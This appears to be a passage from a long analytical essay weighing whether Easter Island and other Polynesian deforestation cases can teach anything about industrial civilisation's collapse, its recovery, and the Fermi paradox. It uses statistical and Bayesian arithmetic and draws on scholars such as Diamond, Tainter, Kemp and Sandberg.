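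The link between isolation and deforestation fits this idea, because people who cannot leave or import what they need have to take more from their own land. But isolation here means distance, which doesn't always show how often people travelled between islands, since nearby islands might be at war while distant ones might trade every year.

Relying on neighbours was risky. Kirch agrees with Diamond that losing the "lifeline" to Mangareva was crucial for Pitcairn and Henderson, although people lived on Henderson for another 150 years or so. New contacts could also be worse than none, as they were for the Rapanui when slave ships came.

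### How local were the outcomes?

Islands whose people spoke closely related languages tended to have lost similar amounts of forest, but this link with ancestry disappeared once Atkinson and colleagues allowed for the environment and distance. They conclude that people responded fairly quickly to the conditions they found, rather than keeping the destructive or careful habits of the first settlers for centuries. *Dynamic Sustainability, Resource Management, and Collective Action on Two Atolls* (Cramb and Thompson, 2022) likewise describes people forming new institutions from their traditions and surroundings.

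After allowing for the environment, Atkinson and colleagues found no sign that neighbouring islands had more similar deforestation scores than distant ones. Neighbours did resemble each other in how much introduced trees had replaced forest, even after the team allowed for environment, farming and land ownership. Voyagers may have passed seedlings and gardening knowledge from island to island, but unmeasured regional conditions could also explain the pattern.

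No comparable study covers the survival of the islands' people, but neighbours probably mattered more to small populations. Mangaia's 3,000 people largely determined their own fate, whereas the few on Henderson relied on voyages that chiefs on another island may have ended.

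## What can islands tell us about a planet?

The people of Henderson relied on voyages from elsewhere, but nobody brings supplies to the Earth. Tainter compares Pitcairn and Henderson to the International Space Station. If its supply flights stopped, he argues, historians would not wonder at the astronauts' fate or draw wider lessons from it. Any lesson for a planet must come from islands whose people lived off local resources, such as Rapa Nui and Tikopia.

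To argue from such islands to technological civilisations, we would need to show that islanders who used up a vital resource usually lost most of their people as a result, that an industrial planet shares whatever caused those losses, and that other inhabited planets resemble ours. The Polynesian record offers little evidence that islands that lost their trees usually lost people as well. The comparison is still worth considering, because even a rare failure could reveal a mechanism that also works on a larger scale.

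### The case for the comparison

In a talk printed in ECSP Report (2004), Diamond said he considers Easter Island such a pure case because it was isolated, with no friends to send help and no enemies to invade. When a society with neighbours fails, one of them often conquers it, and historians then argue over whether invasion or exhausted land caused the failure, as they have over Rome. On a remote island, they can usually rule out conquest.

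The Earth is even more isolated than Easter Island was. The Rapanui had some contact with Native Americans, whereas we know of nobody beyond the Earth and have nowhere else to live. Diamond also compares the island's 11 clans to the countries of a globalised world, because the clans depended on one another for food and other supplies.

Diamond also argues that individual interests work against restraint. In *Easter's End*, he suggests that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on felling trees would have overruled anyone who warned against it. There is no record of such a dispute, but the incentive is real. If 11 equal clans share a forest, a clan that fells a tree keeps the whole benefit and bears only an eleventh of the harm. It gains as long as the total harm is less than 11 times the benefit.

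Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, counts 205 states in the world today. If they were equal, each would gain from burning fuel unless the total harm exceeded 205 times its own benefit. Real states are very unequal, and the largest suffer enough of the damage they cause to have some reason to act alone. Even so, restraint is probably harder for states than for clans on a small island, who could easily watch one another.

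Frank's case relies on physics and population biology. He told Scientific American that a civilisation is, to some degree, "just a mechanism for transforming energy on a planetary surface", and that living things consume energy and excrete waste whatever they are made of. He compares studying only the Earth to being a doctor who has examined only one patient. Studying other planets has already helped. The climate models that revealed the danger of nuclear winter relied heavily on data about Martian dust storms.

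But we can only learn about climate from Mars. To learn how a civilisation reacts to the damage it does, Frank has to look at past societies on Earth. His description of a civilisation, as something that turns energy into people and waste, leaves out that reaction. It fits both the Tikopians and the Rapanui, but the Tikopians replaced their forest with tree gardens.

### A stock of fuel instead of a yearly harvest

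Islanders lived mainly on what grew each year, while industry burns fuel that took millions of years to form. Industrial societies must therefore eventually switch to another resource, but that change is easier to survive than the loss of a food supply.

Kemp estimates that a hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe used about 4,000 kilocalories of energy a day, including food and heating. The average European now uses around 230,000. Islanders would starve if they lost nine-tenths of their harvest, but a European could lose that share of today's energy and still have nearly six times as much as the hunter-gatherer.

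The margin is smaller than these figures suggest. Farmers need fuel for fertiliser, machinery and transport, and three crops (wheat, rice and maize) supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. An abrupt loss of fuel could cause famine long before energy use fell to ancient levels.

The comparison with Easter Island, where people had too few trees, can also make us worry about running out of fossil fuels, when our problem is having more coal than we can safely burn. In 1995, for example, Diamond warned that, on its present course, the world would exhaust its fossil fuels by the time his eight-year-old sons reached his age, in the mid-2040s.

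### Many societies on one planet

There are reasons to expect a planet to be safer than an island. If one country fails, others can take in its people and resettle its land. Countries can also copy whatever works elsewhere, as many have done with solar power.

Suppose a planet has ten large societies, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given century. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in ten billion. If there is also a one-in-100 chance of something that would ruin them all, such as repeated harvest failures across the world, the chance that all ten fail rises to about one in 100, and adding more societies would barely reduce it.

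Trade and a shared atmosphere make countries more likely to suffer the same disasters, although trade also lets them help one another. Tainter writes in an article from Utah State University that connected societies can support their neighbours in a crisis or all collapse together. Copying can also be dangerous, since countries copied coal power from one another long before they copied solar.

### Foresight and bigger tools

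In a 2000 lecture, Diamond weighed modern ecological knowledge against today's much larger population and more powerful machinery. By his figures, ten thousand islanders with stone tools took many centuries to clear one island, while billions of people with bulldozers can clear vast forests in decades.

Modern people can at least see the damage coming. Diamond thought that the Rapanui might not have noticed their forest shrinking from year to year. Scientists, however, have measured the carbon dioxide in the air throughout its rise of about 22 per cent since the late 1980s, so a lack of warning would not explain a failure by industrial societies to stop in time.

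Diamond's main reason for hope in 1995 was that we, unlike the Rapanui, have books and histories of doomed societies. Written records may not be enough, though. The Third Dynasty of Ur, a Mesopotamian state of about 2100 to 2000 BCE, had writing and a large bureaucracy, yet it probably ruined its farmland by irrigating too much, which brought salty groundwater to the surface. Tainter reports that grain yields, which had averaged 2,030 litres per hectare in earlier centuries, fell to 1,134 under the dynasty and to 718 by 1700 BCE.

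Tainter concludes that the rulers either did not hear about the damage or did not change their minds when they did. One specialist doubts that salt played so large a part. Even if that is right, records help only if the people in charge act on them.

Governments can change course, though this seems to be rare on a large scale. Tainter suggests that the Byzantine Empire may be the only large, complex society in history to have systematically simplified itself, which it did after losing its richest provinces in the seventh century.

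Science can also find substitutes, but Tainter argues that each new solution tends to cost more than the last. *Your Book Review*, an essay on his 1988 book, gives his figures for American energy production. After allowing for inflation, a dollar invested in 1960 yielded about 2.25 million British thermal units, and a dollar invested in 1976 yielded 1.85 million, 18 per cent less. However, the 1976 figure comes soon after the 1973 oil crisis, and returns do not always fall, as solar electricity has since become much cheaper.

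### Harm from outside

Rapa Nui's worst disaster, the slave raids and the smallpox that followed, came from overseas. As far as anyone knows, the Earth has no neighbours who could raid it. Diamond finds some comfort in this, because he thinks people cause their own biggest risks today and can therefore control them.

But the raiders and the Rapanui lived on the same planet, so for the Earth as a whole the raids were an internal event, in which some people destroyed another society for profit. People can still destroy other societies, and Kemp puts the nuclear stockpile at around 10,000 warheads. War could wreck an industrial civilisation that had never overshot its resources, so the raids may be a better warning for a planet than the loss of the palms.

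### Twenty islands or two?

A large number of islands might seem to make up for the weaknesses of any one comparison. But Galton's problem arises here too: the islands are not independent cases, since related settlers brought much the same crops and tools to all of them. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If any two of n islands have outcomes with correlation ρ, it is:

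effective sample = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 islands and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 2. Adding more islands barely helps:

| Correlation between islands | Effective sample from 20 islands | Effective sample from 180 islands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose that 6 of the 20 islands, or 30 per cent, failed. If the islands' outcomes were independent, the standard error, a measure of the likely error from chance, would be about 10 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes, it would be about 33 points, so the true rate could be almost anything.

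The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Atkinson and colleagues used a measure called Pagel's lambda, which is 0 when closely related peoples are no more alike than distantly related ones, and 1 when similarities follow the family tree as closely as they would if traits changed randomly along its branches. For deforestation, they found a lambda of 0.54. After they allowed for environment and distance, ancestry accounted for only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation.

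On this evidence, the islands are nearly independent cases for studying what causes deforestation in the Pacific, but they are much less useful for generalising to a planet. Comparing closely related societies with distantly related ones cannot reveal the effect of anything all the islanders shared, such as stone tools or the lack of fossil fuels. An industrial planet differs from the islands in these respects, and studying more islands would not show how much those differences matter.

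### How much does one island count?

A Bayesian calculation, which updates a degree of belief as evidence comes in, shows how much the answer depends on Rapa Nui. The probabilities here are invented. Under one hypothesis, "general collapse", 60 per cent of societies that strip a vital resource soon lose more than half their people. Under its rival, "occasional collapse", 20 per cent do. We begin by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely.

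If Rapa Nui crashed, the probability of general collapse rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. If most of its people survived, it falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33 per cent.

Two further assumptions reduce the effect. The first is that some crashes might take so long that the society would still have been standing when the slave ships came. The second is that technological civilisations probably do not follow the same rule as islands. The last row below uses a one-in-five chance that they do, and otherwise leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

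| Assumption | General collapse if Rapa Nui crashed | General collapse if most people survived |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes come soon | 75% | 33% |
| Half of all crashes come too late to observe | 75% | 44% |
| Crashes come soon, but the rule has one chance in five of applying to technological civilisations | 55% | 47% |

Anyone only 90 per cent sure that most Rapanui survived should raise the 33 per cent in the first row to about 38.

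On these numbers, the new evidence from Rapa Nui greatly affects claims about islands but has little effect on claims about planets. Writers who consider the island highly relevant to our future have to count its people's survival against their case, and the more a crash there would have supported that case, the more the survival weakens it.

### Famous ruins and missing witnesses

The calculation above treats Rapa Nui as a randomly chosen island. Suppose instead that writers searched ten deforested islands for one that had crashed. They would almost certainly find one if collapse were general, but would still have an 89 per cent chance of finding one if collapse were only occasional. Finding a crash would therefore raise the probability of general collapse only from 50 to 53 per cent.

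This discount doesn't apply to the evidence of survival. Rapa Nui became famous because its bare hills and fallen statues made it look like the site of a disaster. If even that island kept most of its people, ruins are a poor guide to what happened to the people who lived there.

Kemp describes a similar bias in archaeology generally. Palaces, temples and rich graves are the easiest to find, although most people were foragers or farmers who left few traces. When people move from a city to the countryside, they can almost disappear from the record, and archaeologists may struggle to tell whether they moved away or died.

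Written sources have their own bias, because the people who could write often had the most to lose. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a poet complained that poor men now owned tombs and beds. Kemp notes that the graves of ordinary Egyptians did become richer then, and that there is little evidence of mass death.

The opposite bias affects societies that vanish completely, since nobody is left to tell their story. Kemp says Native Americans have no traditions about Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi that lost half its population within 50 years and later emptied. Small, poor settlements are even easier to miss, and both studies of Pacific deforestation left out Pitcairn and Henderson. Researchers therefore probably undercount small failures and overstudy grand ones, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

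### How often did societies elsewhere collapse?

Tainter describes nearly two dozen collapses in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. Because the sample includes only collapses, it cannot show how often societies avoid one. Kemp uses a broader sample of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. States lasted 326 years on average, while empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155 years.

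If a state were equally likely to end at any age, an average lifespan of 326 years would mean about a 26 per cent chance of ending in any century. But a state can end because a rival annexes it, while its people go on farming much as before. Kemp reserves "societal collapse" for cases where government, economy and population break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time, and says that most states did not end this way. The rate of societal collapse must therefore be well below 26 per cent a century, and the rate of collapse through overshoot lower still.

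Other scholars also think complete collapse is unusual. *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience* (McAnany and Yoffee, 2010) introduces *Questioning Collapse*, a volume of essays which argues that resilience in a crisis is the main theme of human history. *Collapse?*, in *Science*, reports on a meeting in Cambridge where researchers called true social collapse rare. These scholars have mostly re-examined famous failures, so their cases, like Diamond's, are not a random sample.

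Scholars disagree about Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico. According to Diamond, its farmers cut down the nearby woodland and hauled in about 200,000 trees, some from 50 miles away. They survived droughts around 1040 and 1090. When another began in about 1130, their population was larger and they had no empty land to move to, and they abandoned the canyon within decades. Diamond calls environmental decline the ultimate cause and drought the final trigger. Because of the drought, Tainter does not count Chaco as a case of simple overshoot. *Questioning Collapse* includes Chaco among societies that only "purportedly" collapsed.

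Diamond thinks that many of the people starved or killed one another and that the survivors moved to other settled areas. Whether that was a collapse depends partly on whether we judge by what happened to the place or to the people. That distinction would not apply to a planet, because the survivors would have no other settled area to move to.

The definition matters for modern cases too. Instead of Tainter's loss of complexity, UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* proposes the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet basic needs. Somalia's central government fell in 1991. Kemp reports that a decade later, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. Tainter would count this as a collapse, but on UBC's definition it might not be one. (The comparison passes over the many Somalis who died in the war and famine of the early 1990s.)

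Kemp thinks the eastern Mediterranean of the Late Bronze Age is a better guide to a connected world than Diamond's small, isolated societies. Its kingdoms and empires traded closely until about 1200 BCE, when the network collapsed in less than a century. That collapse is a better model of how trouble spreads, though Egypt and Assyria survived and people could still move elsewhere. The Earth today is linked by trade, as the Bronze Age kingdoms were, and isolated, as Rapa Nui was. No large society in the past was both.

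Tainter says that humanity "tends to muddle through", whereas Kemp, in *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025), calls self-destruction the most likely outcome. By Kemp's own account most past states did not collapse, so his forecast depends on whether nuclear weapons, climate change and other new dangers have made the world more fragile. Tainter's view cannot rest on the past alone either, because past societies muddled through when the survivors of a failure could usually find help or land elsewhere.

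## Would a collapse be permanent, and could it explain why no other civilisation is seen?

After a planet-wide collapse, survivors would have to rebuild with whatever resources were left. In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that once the coal, oil and high-grade ores have gone, no species can make "the long climb from primitive conditions to high-level technology", so each planetary system gets "one chance, and one chance only" (*Of Men and Galaxies*, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History).

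If Hoyle was right, a collapse would permanently end industry on a planet. That would also suggest an answer to the Fermi paradox, because a planet whose civilisation had collapsed would never again produce signals that others could detect.

### Scrap, coal and charcoal

Ord takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Precipice* he argues that reforging iron from old railings is much easier than smelting it from ore, and that abandoned mines would give survivors better access to coal than people had in the eighteenth century.

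He is surely right about metals. Industry has moved them from rock into cities, mostly in a purer form, and remelting aluminium takes only about 5 per cent of the energy needed to make it from ore.

Early industry needed little coal compared with what remains. Britain mined very roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850. The world now mines more than four times as much every year, and known reserves still hold about a trillion tonnes. It is less certain that survivors of a collapse could reach them. Deep mines flood when the pumps stop, and steam engines were first used to pump out mines. Open-cut mines, where thick seams lie near the surface, would be more useful to people with hand tools.

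The philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but in a 2022 tweet collected by upcarta he made an exception for a world that has used up all its fossil fuels. He has proposed that philanthropists buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* is based on about 50 hours of research into whether this could be done, and concentrates on the United States and Australia, where it looked most promising. Leaving the coal unburned would limit warming and could preserve a reserve of fuel for survivors of a collapse.

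The cause of a collapse therefore affects the chance of recovery. A society that ran out of cheap fuel, as Jevons feared, would leave little for its successors to burn. One that failed because of warming or war would leave plenty of coal, though anyone who used it to rebuild would warm the planet further. On Earth, warming is a more serious danger than running out of fuel, so Hoyle's argument applies less well to fossil-fuelled failure than it first seems to.

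In a 2015 essay for Aeon, the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell considered whether people could rebuild industry without any coal. In an extract published as *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, he explains that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to raise steam but cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Industry has few good ways to produce that much heat without burning something, but it could burn charcoal.

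The usual objection is that charcoal would take too much forest. Dartnell describes a strong version of it in *Aliens may be rare because coal is rare*, a BBC Sky at Night Magazine review of a paper by Lincoln Taiz and colleagues. He writes that British ironmaking in 1720 would have needed 830,000 tonnes of wood, and that this meant felling a forest almost the size of Great Britain every year.

The two figures are inconsistent. Woodland cut and left to regrow yields about 5 tonnes per hectare a year, so 830,000 tonnes requires about 1,660 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Great Britain. The comparison is more accurate for the 1850s, when the country made roughly a hundred times as much iron. Charcoal could therefore support a modest iron industry but not the mass production of the nineteenth century. A small population surrounded by regrown forest might manage reasonably well. Lall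 (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, notes that some ironmakers in Brazil still use charcoal.

Water can drive machines too. Malm (2013), in *From water to steam*, argues that British cotton mills switched to steam while water power was still plentiful and cheap, largely because steam let owners build in towns, where workers were easier to find and control. If so, mechanised factories could develop without coal.

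Taiz and colleagues reply that dams and solar panels large enough to matter depend on metalworking that only the coal-fired Industrial Revolution made possible. Dartnell, who is not entirely convinced by their paper, raises a similar worry in a passage reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that he wonders whether anyone without easy access to coal would have tried them. This is a serious obstacle for people inventing industry from nothing, but less so for people who know that engines work and have some broken ones to take apart.

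Survivors would still need to understand what they found. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) discusses "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, and stores such as the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples. It points out that knowing what a bicycle is differs from knowing how to ride one. People who study warnings for nuclear waste sites face a related problem, since the messages must make sense to readers thousands of years from now.

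A slow, limited recovery therefore looks more likely than none, but there is only one precedent for industrialisation. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Collections* (2022), an essay on why Rome had no industrial revolution, that farming began independently in many places, whereas industry began largely in one place and spread from there. It spread too quickly for us to know whether other regions would have invented it themselves, so we can't tell how long a second industrial revolution would take. A delay of 10,000 years, which would seem permanent to the people living through it, is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

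### Ten futures with collapse and recovery

Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapses over 1,000 years. They used ten imagined futures for a civilisation that begins on Earth, with names such as "Golden Age" and "Big Brother is Watching".

In each simulated year, an active civilisation gains a fixed amount of technology and uses up a fixed amount of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or when a chance disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a set number of years. When it restarts, it has a fraction of its original resources. Its duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which it is active.

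The table gives the main settings for six of the futures, and the average duty cycle over 200 runs of each.

| Future | Starting stock | Used per year | Years dormant | Stock recovered | Yearly chance of disaster | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 | 0.87 |
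| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 | 0.91 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 0.05% | 0.99 |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | none | all | 0 | 1.00 |

"Living with the Land" has the lowest duty cycle of the ten. At 2.5 units a year, the first 600 units last 240 years. After a century of dormancy, the civilisation gets back 60 units, which last 24 years. Each later cycle takes 124 years, so six fit into the remaining 760 years. The civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 of the 1,000 years, a duty cycle of 0.38.

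Most of those active years come from the original stock, which the civilisation can use only once. In the later cycles it is active for 24 of every 124 years, or 19 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 years the duty cycle would drop to about 0.21.

Even 0.38 overstates how well this civilisation does, because "active" means only that it has some resources left. It keeps a fifth of its technology at each collapse and has just 24 years to rebuild. By the fourth active period its technology peaks at about a fifth of the starting level and never exceeds that afterwards, so it might have no radio.

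Blanco and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in the seven futures that always collapse. They report that the rate of resource use and the share of resources recovered generally mattered most. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", in which disasters strike about once every 200 years and cause most of the collapses.

For "Living with the Land", the length of the dormant period looks just as important. Applying the published rules without random variation gives these results:

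| Change to "Living with the Land" | Active years out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 384 |
| Use resources half as fast | 624 |
| Recover 80% of the stock instead of 10% | 700 |
| Lie dormant for 5 years instead of 100 | 865 |

Blanco and colleagues say they chose these settings to suit each story rather than deriving them from observation. Some of the choices are odd. They describe "Living with the Land" as a low-impact society, yet it uses resources faster than any of the others. In the model, a disaster also wipes out a civilisation's entire stock of resources, and only part of it returns, whereas a real war or epidemic would leave most of the coal and ore in the ground.

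Technology never slows the use of resources in this model either. A civilisation can become far more advanced without learning to use less or finding a substitute, so one that uses a limited stock must eventually exhaust it. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest linking technology to resource use in future work. The simulations show the combined effects of the model's assumptions, but they cannot show how often real civilisations would collapse or recover.

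The paper also proposes that low duty cycles help to explain the Fermi paradox, because a civilisation that is often dormant is harder to detect. This effect is too small to explain much, because even if every civilisation in the galaxy had a duty cycle of 0.38, astronomers would still expect to see more than a third as many as if all were permanently active. Some traces would also outlast the dormant periods. The refrigerant CFC-12 stays in the air for about 140 years, and carbon tetrafluoride, another industrial gas, for about 50,000.

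### Does unsustainable growth explain the silence?

Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution, by contrast, relies on limits to growth. They were answering the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who assumed in 1975 that a spacefaring species would settle the nearest stars, that its colonies would settle more, and so on. At a tenth of the speed of light, the settlers would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Since no settlers are on Earth, Hart concluded that no other spacefaring species exists.

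Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that Hart's reasoning rules out only civilisations that keep growing exponentially. Not all human societies grow this way, and they give the !Kung San of the Kalahari, whose numbers grew slowly, as an example. A fast-growing civilisation might also have filled the galaxy and then collapsed, leaving survivors or ruins that nobody has noticed. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest looking for small probes in our solar system, since a slow-growing civilisation could still have sent some.

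Doubts about Easter Island don't undermine their argument, because nothing can grow exponentially for ever with finite resources. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculated how soon waste heat would limit energy use on Earth, and then found the solution "a compelling possibility". In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) infers that any lasting alien society will have a steady or shrinking economy.

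Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism that would force civilisations to stop growing. They start from research on cities, which found that income, patents, crime and energy use rise faster than population. In a simplified form, the growth equation from that research is:

dN/dt = aN^β − cN

N is the population, a sets how strongly people's output drives growth, and c is the amount of resources needed to maintain them. The exponent β is about 1.2 for several features of modern cities. If β were 1, growth would be exponential and N would stay finite. If β is greater than 1, growth keeps speeding up, and N would become infinite on a definite date.

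If the population initially grows at a rate g and maintenance takes few resources, that date is 1/((β − 1)g) years away. With β at 1.2 and growth of 1 per cent a year, it is 500 years away. No real population can become infinite, so before then the society must either collapse or make an innovation large enough to restart the process.

Each restart leaves less time than the last. If a society has ten times as many people when it restarts, and a and β have not changed, the next deadline is about 315 years away. Wong and Bartlett expect that a civilisation whose members all communicate as if they lived in one huge city will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them. They call the resulting collapse "burnout". Their alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation sees the danger in time and chooses stability over growth.

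Civilisations would not fill the galaxy in either case, because those that burn out would be short-lived and those that awaken, though they could last very long, would have no wish to expand. As small examples of awakening, Wong and Bartlett mention the recovery of the ozone layer, the 1982 agreement to stop commercial whaling, and the fall in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000.

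They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis and that alien societies may not form anything like cities. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that a pattern among cities need not hold for a civilisation. The pattern varies even among cities, and in India crime rises more slowly than population, with a β of about 0.87. They also argue that when Babylon and Angkor fell, neighbouring states took over their people and skills, so these were local reorganisations rather than the end of civilisation. Governments can also study other societies' crises, and some may learn enough to keep growing safely.

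The world's population is another counterexample. Von Hoerner's failed forecast for 2026 came from the same kind of equation, with a β of 2. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that it implied about 25 billion people by the late 2010s, when the real number was about 7.5 billion. People had smaller families, which averted the deadline without a collapse or any collective decision to stop growing. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might become stable by accident, which would mean that burnout and deliberate restraint are not the only possibilities.

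### A single colony ship

Collapse or an end to growth can explain why we see no other civilisations only if every civilisation, not just most of them, collapses or stops growing before launching a successful colony. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that every culture of every species will share behaviour that is plausible for one. Hart had made the same point with imaginary aliens from the star Vega, who might have had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC but whose descendants a thousand years later could have felt differently.

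Wright and colleagues also argue that a civilisation can spread without growing quickly. They imagine ships travelling at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as existing probes, with each settled system launching one every 10,000 years. As stars drift, they carry colonies close to new stars. Even at this pace, settlers would reach the whole galaxy within 100 million to a billion years.

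Slow growth would therefore not stop a civilisation from spreading. A stable civilisation might spread more reliably than an unstable one, because it would have longer to launch ships. It would not need to be overcrowded to send them. Ships could never carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet, and small groups might leave for religious or political reasons, as some European colonists did.

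Once a colony can support itself, a disaster on the home planet no longer destroys the species. Even if warming limits growth on most planets, as it did on those Savitch and colleagues simulated, a civilisation that launched one successful colony before its decline could still spread.

This reply is weakest in assuming that a ship could settle another star system. At the assumed speed, a journey to a nearby star takes about 100,000 years, roughly 20 times as long as people have had writing. The passengers or machines would have to survive the journey and then found a colony that needed no supplies from home. The people of Henderson could not sustain a permanent settlement even though their neighbours were only a few days' sail away. Interstellar settlement may simply be too hard, in which case we cannot infer from the silence whether civilisations collapse.

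This calculation assumes, for the sake of argument, that any civilisation that avoids failure eventually settles the whole galaxy. If civilisations fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the failure rate raised to the power of the number of civilisations. The table uses invented failure rates.

| Share of civilisations that fail | Chance that all 10 fail | Chance that all 100 fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
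|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Fossil-fuelled growth could be the most common way for civilisations to fail and still not explain why we see no others. If 100 civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 90 per cent had failed, about ten would have avoided failure, and any one of them could have filled the galaxy. A failure rate that high would still be terrible news for humanity.

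If civilisations can recover from collapse, the silence is even harder to explain. One failure per planet would be enough if Hoyle is right that each planet gets only one chance, but with many chances, every attempt has to fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a planet has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Collapse can therefore explain the silence only if it is nearly universal and nearly always permanent.

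### What the silence says about the failure rate

There may be no missing civilisations to explain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, traced the puzzle to the way people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years those species stay detectable, so collapse usually enters the equation through L.

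People normally use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little they know. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine unknown factors multiplied together, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we replace each with its average, 0.1, the chance of a civilisation at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if we keep the full range for each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent, because several factors can easily be small at once, which makes their product tiny.

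In the real equation, the greatest uncertainty is how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used a range for this spanning many tens of powers of ten. Their mean for N is 27 million civilisations, but their median is 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent before accounting for the lack of evidence for other civilisations, and at between 53 and 99.6 per cent afterwards. Where the estimate falls in that range depends on what astronomers would have noticed. The failure to find radio signals from nearby stars hardly raises it, while the absence of settlers raises it a great deal.

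The silence lowers their median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but it lowers their estimate of how long civilisations last by at most half. The fraction of planets with life could be almost unimaginably small, so it is the most likely reason if N is low. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

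A simpler calculation shows why this depends on how sure we are that civilisations arise often. Suppose that they have either almost never arisen in our galaxy or arisen 1,000 times, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that 99.99 per cent of them fail and a 90 per cent chance that only half do. If we start by thinking that civilisations are equally likely to be rare or common, seeing no others raises the probability of near-universal failure from 10 to 17 per cent. If we start 95 per cent sure that they are common, it rises to 67 per cent.

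Discovering that life had begun independently on Mars would therefore be worrying. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he hoped searches there would find nothing, because evidence that life starts easily would make it more likely that the Great Filter lies ahead of us. But intelligence could be rare even if simple life were common. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about these earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

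Industry might also be rare for reasons that pose no threat to us. Balbi and Frank argue in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) that fire needs more oxygen than some complex life does, so a planet could have intelligent inhabitants who never smelt metal. Taiz and colleagues suggest that most planets lack coal. Either shortage would lower the Drake equation's estimate of the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, but Earth had enough oxygen and coal for humanity to industrialise.

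If Taiz and colleagues are right, nearly every industrial civilisation began by burning coal and so faced the danger of fossil-fuelled growth. Industrial civilisations would also be so rare that our part of the galaxy could have no others, whether or not they tended to fail.

The absence of visible civilisations is least informative about the failure rates that matter most for whether fossil-fuelled growth is a common way to fail. If 1,000 civilisations had arisen and the survivors could settle the galaxy, we should expect to see some of them whether 20 or 80 per cent had failed. If almost none had arisen, we should expect to see none at either failure rate.
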